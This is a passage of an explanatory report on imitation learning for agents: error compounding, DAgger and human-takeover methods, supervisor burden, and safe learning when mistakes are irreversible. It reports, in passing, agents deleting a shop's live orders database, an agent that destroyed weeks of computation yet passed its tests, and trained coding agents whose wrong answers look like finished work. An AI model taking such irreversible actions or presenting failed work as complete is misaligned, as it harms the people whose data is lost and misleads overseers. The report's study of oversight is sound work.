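Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the drift can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The chance that the policy makes a mistake somewhere along the expert's path is then at most e × T. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run and do badly at every step, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives the most that copying can add to the expert's cost:

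e × T².

If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most e × T. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this limit is 1, while the cloning bound is 100. Since no step can cost more than 1, a run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100, so the cloning bound guarantees nothing. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the cloning bound rises from 1 for a task of 100 steps to 100 for a task of 1,000.

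Some problems do reach this worst case. Because e is an average, a policy with e = 0.01 could make a mistake at the first of 100 steps every time and agree with the expert everywhere else on the expert's path. If that mistake leaves it lost for good, all 100 steps go wrong. If it instead has a 1% chance of getting lost at each step, about 37 steps go wrong on average, because the mistake usually comes later or not at all.

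Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that is closer to writing text. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it is always given the correct previous item, and it is wrong 1% of the time. In use, it has only its own previous answer, and by Kääriäinen's formula it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items. A language model's input also includes the text it has already written, along with any mistakes.

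### Corrections where the agent went wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's advice at the states the learner itself has reached. It works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every state the policy reached, the expert names the action they would have taken there.
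4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in a final check.

In early rounds the expert may also control some of the steps, because a poor policy would otherwise reach states that a better one never will.

When the learner's car drifts towards the kerb, the expert driver labels that position "steer left", and the next policy trains on that example. On the floating track, with one lap of data per round, the car trained with DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which picks at random among several policies, the car still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

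Training an agent on corrected versions of its own failed runs is close to DAgger, while adding more examples of engineers doing the job properly is closer to adding more expert laps in the racing game. DAgger also removes the need to find the decisive error, because the expert labels every state, including those that led up to the failure. But labelling every state takes a lot of work. In the racing game, 15 rounds at about 1,000 data points a lap needed about 15,000 labels. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds that it can be unsafe to leave the learner in control while the expert only gives advice, and that the advice probably gets worse when the expert doesn't experience its effects.

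With enough rounds, the extra cost of DAgger's policy over the expert's is at most about

u × e × T.

Here e is the policy's error rate in the states its own actions lead to, and u is the recoverability constant, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it.

The bound comes from comparing runs in which the expert takes over at different steps. If the expert takes over after step 40 instead of after step 39, the only difference is who acts at step 40. The policy picks a different action from the expert with probability e, and that action adds at most u, so the change adds at most u × e on average. Going from a run performed entirely by the expert to one performed entirely by the policy takes T such changes, which together add at most T × u × e on average.

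With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bounds are as follows.

| Method | Cost of the worst single mistake (u) | Calculation | Most it can add to the expert's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | not used | 0.01 × 100² | 100 |
| DAgger | 2 | 2 × 0.01 × 100 | 2 |
| DAgger | 10 | 10 × 0.01 × 100 | 10 |
| DAgger | 100 (equal to T) | 100 × 0.01 × 100 | 100 |

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because a 1% error rate is harder to reach in the odd states a learner gets into than on the expert's path. The proof also assumes that some available policy can copy the expert well across all the collected states, and that the training problem has a mathematical property, strong convexity, that neural network training generally lacks.

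### Mistakes nobody can repair

A good driver can bring a car that has drifted towards the kerb back into its lane within a few steps, so u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, no driver can recover it, every remaining step costs the maximum, and u can be as large as T. DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's.

Likewise, if the shop's agent gives the new database the wrong name, an engineer can rename it in a step or two. But if the agent deletes the customers' orders and no other copy exists, an engineer can't restore them, even by taking over at the next step. Expert correction therefore stops mistakes from compounding only where somebody can repair them. A single irreversible action that the agent can take is enough to cancel the guarantee, because u is the cost of the worst mistake.

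The average loss may be much smaller than this worst case. Suppose the agent makes one mistake per run on average. Of every 100 mistakes, 99 can be repaired at a loss of 2 each, and one is irreversible, with a loss of 100. The average loss is then about 3, a third of it from irreversible mistakes. But if the lost orders are worth 10,000 on the same scale, the average rises to about 102, nearly all of it from irreversible mistakes. The constant u is essentially Christiano's ρ, so his low-stakes argument fails at the same point.

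Irreversible mistakes also make DAgger hard to use, because the method collects corrections by letting the policy go wrong. In the racing game this did no harm, since the game put the kart back on the track after every fall. The shop's developers would have to collect corrections in a sandbox rather than on the live system.

Liu and colleagues note that the recoverability assumption often fails in risky environments, and they propose that the expert step in before the action happens. Their method, AdapMen, compares the learner's proposed action with the expert's. If the learner's action would be worse by more than a threshold p, the expert takes control. The bound on the extra cost becomes

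p × T + d × e × T²,

where d is the share of steps at which the learner's action is that much worse, and e is the learner's error rate on the corrections it was trained on. With e = 0.01, T = 100, p = 0.02 and d = 0.05, this comes to 2 + 5 = 7. With p = 0 the expert controls the whole run, which is ordinary cloning, and the bound goes back to 100.

This bound no longer contains the constant u, but someone now has to judge how bad an action is before it runs. In the shop, they would have to know that the "old" database is the live one, which is what the agent got wrong.

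### When copying alone may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer. They studied cloning with log loss, which developers also use to train language models. This loss penalises a policy by the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the expert's action. The penalty is about 0.01 for a probability of 99% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

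Suppose the policy learns from n recordings of an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8 × R × ln(2 × M / δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward for a run and M is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. With 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 recordings, one can be 95% confident that the loss is less than 1% of R, whether a run takes 100 steps or 10,000. (A neural network can represent vastly more than 1,000 policies, and other measures of complexity then replace M.)

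The proof considers whether the policy ever departs from the expert during a run. Until it does, both have been through the same states, so there is no covariate shift. After a departure, the policy can lose at most R. The loss is therefore at most R times the chance of a departure, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows. In Ross and Bagnell's worst case, the policy's rare mistakes are scattered over many runs, so almost every long run contains one. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, training with log loss keeps the share of runs with a departure low, however long the runs are.

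The assumptions are demanding:

- One of the candidate policies acts exactly as the expert does.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the task, and so does the loss.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step, so that a longer task doesn't need a more complex policy.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. If not, then in the worst case the loss shrinks only with the square root of n, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many recordings.

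When these conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can beat cloning on every problem, even if every mistake is easy to repair. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. In a two-step task they constructed, the expert's behaviour is very complicated at the first step and simple at the second. Cloning has to learn both steps, but DAgger can learn to correct any first-step mistake at the second. If no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, task length can matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

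Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As the runs grew from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow noticeably. But they had given the copy the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that an exact match was possible. In another test, a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. It did worse on longer strings, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer strings require.

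### Actions on a continuous scale

A policy that picks words can often match the expert exactly, but one that picks steering angles will be slightly off at practically every step. If the driver turned the wheel by 3.7 degrees and the policy turns it by 3.6, it has already departed from the expert. An argument based on runs with no departure therefore doesn't apply to steering.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies out quickly on its own. If an error grows by 10% at each step, it is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps and 190 million times as large after 200, while T² only goes from 10,000 to 40,000.

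The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The control that steadies one system unsettles the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is controlling. Both systems settle down by themselves, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would not copy the expert. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system of this kind, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

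The proof for stable systems covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state and has no memory. More elaborate policies can avoid the exponential growth in error, and so can ordinary cloning if the recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. When the system is unstable on its own, even elaborate policies can't avoid it in the worst cases.

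*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robot developers already use. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. In a stable system, this gives small errors time to fade before the policy reacts to them.

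The other remedy, for systems that are not stable on their own, is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording. This is like nudging a driver's steering wheel now and then, so that the recordings show how the driver gets back to the middle of the lane. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't require asking the expert repeatedly. In tests on simulated robots, noise worked about as well as more advanced methods that return to the expert each round. On one of the robots, DAgger did worse, partly because its early policies performed so badly.

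Both remedies assume that the expert can bring the system back after a small disturbance. Zhang and colleagues describe this stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. The assumption can fail on a cliff road, where adding noise could send the car over the edge.

### Where language-model agents fit

A language-model agent seems closest to the case that Foster and colleagues studied. It writes text, so its actions are discrete, the same network chooses all of them, and its developers train it with log loss, at least at first. In that case, long tasks need not be harder to copy than short ones. Some robots now run on similar models, which make continuous movements discrete by rounding each one to one of a limited set of tokens, the units of text a language model handles. Cao and Xie show that the rounding errors grow much more slowly than exponentially if the system is stable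 and the policy's choices change smoothly from state to state.

But it is unclear how well agents meet the assumptions. The engineer who set up the shop's databases knows which one is live, but a recording of her work may show only the name she picked. An agent that sees only the names can't reliably reproduce her choice, however many recordings it learns from, so no candidate policy matches the expert. Engineers also fix the same bug in different ways, which suggests that the slower rate of learning applies.

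Developers train today's agents by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the agents learn partly from situations that their own mistakes created. That should reduce drift in situations similar to the training tasks, but a customer's servers may be quite different. None of the bounds above covers this combination of methods.

Agents do seem to drift. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a step was far more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, although some of it probably arises because errors cluster in harder tasks. The pattern is consistent with the log-loss result, which limits how often a run leaves the expert's path but sets no limit other than R on what happens afterwards.

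For an agent that can delete things, R is the larger problem. If one run can destroy a database worth $100,000, the bound in the example with 10,000 recordings allows an average loss of about $850 a run. Even perfect knowledge of how errors compound would not change that figure. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions reduces R, as long as somebody notices in time, because the loss is then at most the work of cancelling the deletion and redoing the job.

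## How well do human takeovers work in practice?

DAgger needs an expert to name the right action in every state the agent reaches. Most people who supervise an agent simply watch it work, take over when it goes wrong, fix the problem and perhaps hand control back. Each takeover can save the current run, and a recording of it can help train the next version of the agent. The methods for doing this come from robotics and differ mainly in who decides when the human takes control.

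### When the human decides

People choose actions badly when they are not in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that drivers depend on feedback from the car. If the learner drives while the expert turns a wheel that has no effect, the expert gets no feedback. If control switches at random between the two, as it does in DAgger's early rounds, the wheel seems to respond late and the expert may start to overcorrect. The learner then trains on these distorted actions.

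HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the learner drive until the expert judges that the car has entered a dangerous state. The expert then takes the wheel, steers back to a safe position and returns control. The software records the expert's actions only during these recoveries. After each round, the developers add the recordings to the earlier data and train a new policy on all of it.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the policies trained first on 10,000 recorded actions of an expert driver, then on five rounds of about 2,000 more. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy did each once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more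 tests, not as proof. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily. DAgger's policy became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more often, and they suspect that the expert's labels had got worse.

Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of takeovers to estimate which states were risky for the learner. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and they measured how much the networks disagreed each time the expert took over. They averaged the values from the last quarter of takeovers to get a warning threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started below it.

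Human takeovers depend on the expert noticing danger in advance. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit tasks where the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react.

### When the robot asks

A human who decides when to intervene has to watch all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) leaves the decision to the robot, which requests help when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel if several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. It counts as risky if another model estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there. The risk test is needed because a familiar step can still be delicate, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth.

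The user sets a budget, such as requesting help at 1% of steps, and the software sets thresholds that about 1% of earlier states exceed. Once the human takes over, they keep control until the robot would act much as they do and the estimated risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which stops control from switching back and forth. The policy trains only on the human's actions, while the risk estimate also trains on the robot's steps.

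In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the methods started from 30 demonstrations, and cloning got extra ones to match the human effort the other methods used. The takeover figures below are averages per successful training run.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Successes alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
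| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | None | None | 24 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Robot | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Robot | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best robot, but the human took over twice as many actions per run as with HG-DAgger, and some of the advantage may come from the extra data. Hoque and colleagues answer that interruptions are a cost too. They define the burden on the supervisor as

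C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers per run, I is the number of human actions per takeover, and L is the cost of switching attention to the robot and back, measured in steps. By this formula, HG-DAgger's burden is 1.49 × L + 20.3 and ThriftyDAgger's is 0.88 × L + 43.6. The two are equal when L is about 38 steps, so ThriftyDAgger is easier on the human only if an interruption costs more than that. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is a large part of the cost when the human decides.

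A trained robot can also keep requesting help after deployment. With a human available, both methods succeeded in all 20 test runs. In another test, a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, and cloning never succeeded. HG-DAgger succeeded alone in 10 of 15 runs and ThriftyDAgger in 12, and both succeeded in all 15 with human help.

### One person, three robots

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three and did nothing else. With ThriftyDAgger and two earlier methods in which the robot requests help, they played a memory card game until a request came.

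The three robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though people gave the robots their full attention with HG-DAgger. The lower score is probably because it is hard to follow three robots at once. The same people also reported less frustration with ThriftyDAgger.

Letting the robot ask for help does not improve results if it asks at the wrong times. In SafeDAgger, an earlier method, the robot asks for help when it expects to act differently from the human. SafeDAgger interrupted the participants 22 times on average, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger. The robots completed 3.0 tasks with SafeDAgger, fewer than when the participants decided for themselves when to take over.

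Even with the best method, participants supervising three robots spent about half of the session controlling a robot, carrying out about 179 actions in 350 steps. At that rate, six robots would take up all of a person's time, and requests would pile up well before that. More reliable robots would allow larger groups, but this study is small and ran only in simulation, so it provides little evidence about how far the approach scales.

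### When the expert is a model

With a language-model agent, a stronger model can act as the expert and label every turn of thousands of runs, which no engineer would do. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents this way on real software bugs in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The students were two open-weight Qwen3 models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model built for coding.

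At each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher's or the student's action runs. The teacher records the action it would choose at every turn, including those where the student acts, and the student trains to reproduce those choices. The teacher acts on every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% of turns in the second, and 60% in the last three.

The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from real software projects. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

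| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Matching the teacher's word choices on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher takes over and finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

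Mixing the turns beat the strongest earlier method by 3.9 points (about 18 tasks) for the 4B student and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) for the 8B student. If the results were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of two or three points on a test of this size. Both students improved by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the gain is uncertain. On 100 further tasks from the same collection as the training data, the 4B student gained one task and the 8B student gained three.

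Li and colleagues found more direct evidence that the method reduces covariate shift. They let the 4B students work alone on 100 tasks and measured how far the students' predictions differed from the teacher's in the states the students reached. The gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 for the student that copied the teacher's runs, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. For the student trained on mixed turns, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

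The setting was much easier than a live system. Every task started from a fresh copy of the project, so a wrong command could spoil only that run. The teacher was also present at every turn and never got bored. The results suggest that correcting an agent in the states it reaches improves its training, but they don't show whether a person could catch the same agent's mistakes on a company's servers.

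Training may even make such mistakes harder to catch. The untrained 4B model submitted a finished code change in 52.1% of tasks, and the trained one did so in 97.9%. The trained model solved 27.3% of tasks, so about 71% of its runs ended in a wrong answer that looked like completed work, up from about 41% before training. The students that only copied the teacher changed in much the same way, so DAgger isn't the cause. Still, a supervisor who waits for the agent to get stuck will have fewer signs of failure to act on.

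### Can the teacher judge a step as it happens?

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, argue that DAgger does not suit language-model agents. In driving, an expert can usually see at once whether the car is in trouble, but many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. The teacher also makes mistakes, and a student that trains on the teacher's label for every step learns them too.

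SCoRe lets the student attempt the whole task alone. The teacher then reads the full run, finds the earliest error and replaces only that step, and the student continues from there. If the student fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. Most tasks needed at most one correction. The developers keep a corrected run for training only if it ends in the right answer, which removes many of the teacher's bad corrections.

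In a second phase, the student restarts from just before its original error and trains with reinforcement learning. It gets the largest reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for reproducing the teacher's correction.

A 7B student trained to copy a 72B teacher's runs averaged 43.0 across eight sets of mathematical and factual questions. Training on corrected runs raised this to 46.1, and the second phase raised it to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. Reinforcement learning without the corrections reached 48.2. The fully trained student also solved about a quarter of a held-out set of tasks that the student had previously failed even after five corrections.

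The best defense of DAgger is that the teacher labeling a step only has to propose a good next action from the current state, not judge the student's action. If evidence of an earlier mistake appears ten steps later, the teacher can change course then, and the student learns from that too. SCoRe replaces the faulty step, so its corrected runs contain fewer examples of how to recover from a mistake. The gains Li and colleagues report came on coding tasks, where errors often show up late, so step-by-step labels still seem to be of some use when the evidence comes late.

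But the reply holds only if the teacher eventually sees the evidence and responds to it. Li and colleagues dropped runs that produced no valid change to the code, but they did not require the changes to pass the tests. If the teacher mistakes the live database for the test copy, as the online shop's agent did, every label up to the deletion will repeat that mistake, and the student will learn it.

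SCoRe's check on the final result would catch this error in a sandbox if the tests inspected both databases. The method also depends on finding the earliest error, which language models do poorly, as the restarts by Shen and colleagues showed. Picking the wrong error does limited harm here, because the developers keep the run only if the student then succeeds. But a useless correction can look valid if the student would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

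Neither team tested its method against the other's, and their theoretical arguments don't settle which works better for dangerous actions. Lyu and colleagues prove that the student's total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task, but they count every wrong step equally, so deleting the customers' orders counts the same as misspelling a file name.

### When users of web agents step in

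The robot experts in these studies knew their job was to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded what ordinary users do. Twenty people in their twenties each completed 20 tasks on real websites with an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers assigned ten of the tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it, or take over and later hand back control.

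On average, users took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in an assigned task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own. (The published total of 1,476 human steps doesn't fit these averages, which imply about 500.) Users stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, repeated itself, or struggled with menus or captchas. They also stepped in when they realised their instructions had been too vague. Some noticed that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only while watching the agent shop for it.

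A few users took control early to prevent mistakes, especially irreversible ones. They did this particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of an earlier error. This is sensible, but it depends on a failure having already happened.

Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how many steps they took, and whether they handed control back.

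- Hands-off users almost never intervened.
- Collaborative users stepped in fairly early, made a short correction and usually handed back.
- Hands-on users intervened often, usually later in the task, and swapped control with the agent.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

In a set task, the user had to watch the agent act for 93 of the 117 seconds. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, participants answered 4.05 out of 7 on average, which is neutral.

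To reduce this burden, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict at each step whether the user was about to intervene, so that the agent could pause only at those steps. The test set had 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The best fine-tuned model, based on Google's Gemma, predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. It was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The 61.4–63.4% improvement that Guo and colleagues report is relative to the same models before fine-tuning, which did far worse than that rule.

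Other models caught more interventions and interrupted much more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, caught 21 of the 37 but raised about 74 false alarms.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless put their models into a working agent, and 16 people, 12 of them new to the study, tried it. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent, and were more inclined to think it saved time. This is evidence that people like an agent that interrupts them less. It doesn't show that the agent paused at the right moments, because the study measured opinions rather than errors or completed tasks, and didn't assign people to the two agents at random.

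The predictions are also flawed in a way that matters for delayed harm, because the models learn from when users intervened, which isn't always when they should have. If a user overlooks a mistake, the training data marks that step as one where the agent should carry on.

### Mistakes that nobody sees in time

A driver can see the kerb getting closer, but an engineer watching the shop's agent gets no such warning before it deletes the orders. To take over in time, she would have to spot the deletion command among many ordinary ones, know which database it refers to, and stop it within seconds.

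HG-DAgger therefore learns least from delayed or irreversible mistakes. It records only recoveries, so a mistake that nobody notices adds nothing to the training data. If somebody notices late, the recording starts at the first symptom, and the agent learns how to clean up after the mistake. That works for a car that has drifted out of its lane, but if an agent loses the only copy of some orders, there is no recovery to record.

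Letting the agent ask for help doesn't solve this, because it asks only when it seems to be in trouble. If every copy of the policy learned from similar records, they may all mistake the "old" database for the test copy, and their agreement makes the state look familiar. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate measures whether the robot will reach its goal, so it leaves out harm outside that goal. An estimate trained on the run in which an agent destroyed weeks of computation and still passed its tests would have rated the deletion as a good move.

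The two approaches also fail differently when the human is busy. An agent that has requested help sits idle until the human responds, while an agent that relies on the human to step in keeps going unwatched. Under the second approach, each additional agent therefore leaves the others less protected.

The formula for burden gives a rough limit on how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose an engineer supervises coding agents that each need help twice an hour, and each time she spends five minutes working out what the agent has done and five minutes fixing it. Each agent takes 20 minutes an hour, so three agents fill her day. If the agents improve and need help only once every five hours, she could in principle supervise 30. But she would know much less about what each one was doing, so working out what an agent had done would probably take longer, and she would be less likely to spot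 a mistake that it did not report.

How long the human keeps control also matters. Kelly and colleagues found reasons to give people long, uninterrupted stretches of control, because they then act more naturally. But the longer the expert acts, the less the agent trains on states it will reach alone. If the human finishes the task after taking over, nobody finds out whether the agent would have continued correctly after the first correction. If the agent still held the false belief behind its mistake, it might well have repeated the mistake.

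Training with a model as the expert has the same weakness. A student takes every turn when deployed, but the students in the DAgger experiment never took more than 40% of turns on average, so the chance that one of them took a given ten turns in a row was about 1 in 10,000. In another variant, the student starts alone and the teacher finishes. This gives the student longer stretches at the start but none after the takeover, and it solved fewer tasks than turn-by-turn mixing.

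## Can an agent learn safely when one mistake is final?

Correction comes too late when the first mistake is final, so learning theorists have studied whether an agent can learn which actions are fatal without trying them. They have found that it generally can't do so alone, but can under certain conditions if someone who already knows answers its questions.

### Why learning by trial assumes repairable mistakes

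Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. The agent counts as learning if its regret is sublinear, that is, if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. An agent that earns 1 unit less than the best policy in each of its first 100 rounds and matches it afterwards has an average regret of 1 after 100 rounds and 0.0001 after a million. Because early losses average out, the agent can try every action to see what happens and still count as learning.

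*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-action example of how a trap can prevent safe learning. In one environment, the first action earns 1 every round, and the second leads to a state where the agent can only earn 0 from then on. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap. Whatever rule it follows, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, in at least one of the two environments.

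Most guarantees avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by splitting learning into episodes and returning the agent to the start after each one, as the racing game did with the kart. Work on safe learning still uses episodes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) guarantees that its agent meets a safety constraint throughout learning, but measures regret episode by episode. Other theorists compare the agent with the best anyone could do from its current position, so an agent in a trap is rated as performing perfectly.

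*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never be sure that it hasn't missed something better, so it has to keep trying everything. If one option carries a 1% chance of destruction each time, an agent that tries it 1,000 times has about a 0.004% chance of surviving. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-perfect reward forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent is therefore eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, and the paper calls that loss incapacitation.

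For the shop, incapacitation in this sense can be a good thing. An agent whose login can't delete databases can't cause that kind of disaster, and it can still do most of its job. Cohen and colleagues have more general agents in mind, which would lose many other abilities if they lost every means of destroying themselves. Their theorem also concerns agents that rule nothing out in advance, whereas a coding agent starts out knowing that deleting live data is bad. Kosoy similarly argues that people already have the knowledge that would keep the agent out of traps, and that the difficulty is getting it to the agent.

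### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of rewards with a product. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a car crash. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all T rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

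Suppose each round carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average payoff is 0.9999, which looks nearly perfect, but the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, the agent would need a risk of about one in a million per round.

A developer and a customer can therefore see the same agent very differently. If 10,000 shops each run an agent with this risk once a day, the developer sees about one destroyed database a day and a success rate of 99.99%. After each shop has run its agent 10,000 times, 63% of the shops have lost their data.

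Sublinear regret is too weak a goal when one mistake is final. An agent that runs for T rounds with a 1/√T risk of a fatal mistake in each round meets this goal, because its average risk goes to zero as T grows. But over 10,000 rounds, that is a 1% risk per round, which makes survival practically impossible. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret, the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's, to go to zero as the planned run gets longer. They also require the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help must go to zero.

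The agent never sees its payoffs, since in real life people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To use them elsewhere, it needs some link between situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor's action in one situation would be used in another, the extra risk is at most

L × the distance between the two situations,

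where L is a constant. An action that was right in a very similar case is then nearly as safe as the right one.

### Why asking rarely is not enough in general

By the first theorem, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the agent knows L and every situation it will meet.

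To prove it, Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and a coin flip could have decided which. The wrong action does no harm at the edges of a section and the most harm in the middle, where the risk is L divided by twice the number of sections. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An agent therefore can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in its neighbours.

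Suppose there are 1 million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there. It guesses wrong in about half of them, or around 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of surviving is around 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

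The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 61% chance of surviving.

### When asking is enough

The mentor in that proof follows a policy with no pattern to learn. The second theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

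One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "delete a temporary file if it is more than N days old" has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off N deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that situations are not too concentrated on a few points. Otherwise an opponent could keep choosing files whose ages fall just where the agent is still unsure of the cut-off. The theorem doesn't need this requirement if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, but it is infinite even for these cut-off rules.

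Under either condition, an agent can make its total added risk and the fraction of the time it asks questions go to zero. The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a test of whether a situation is familiar.

1. The agent starts with a list of candidate policies and gives them equal weight.
2. In a few rounds, picked at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
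3. In the other rounds it draws one candidate, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
4. It compares the current situation with recorded ones in which the mentor chose that same action. If one is close enough, the agent takes the action. If none is, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and records the case.

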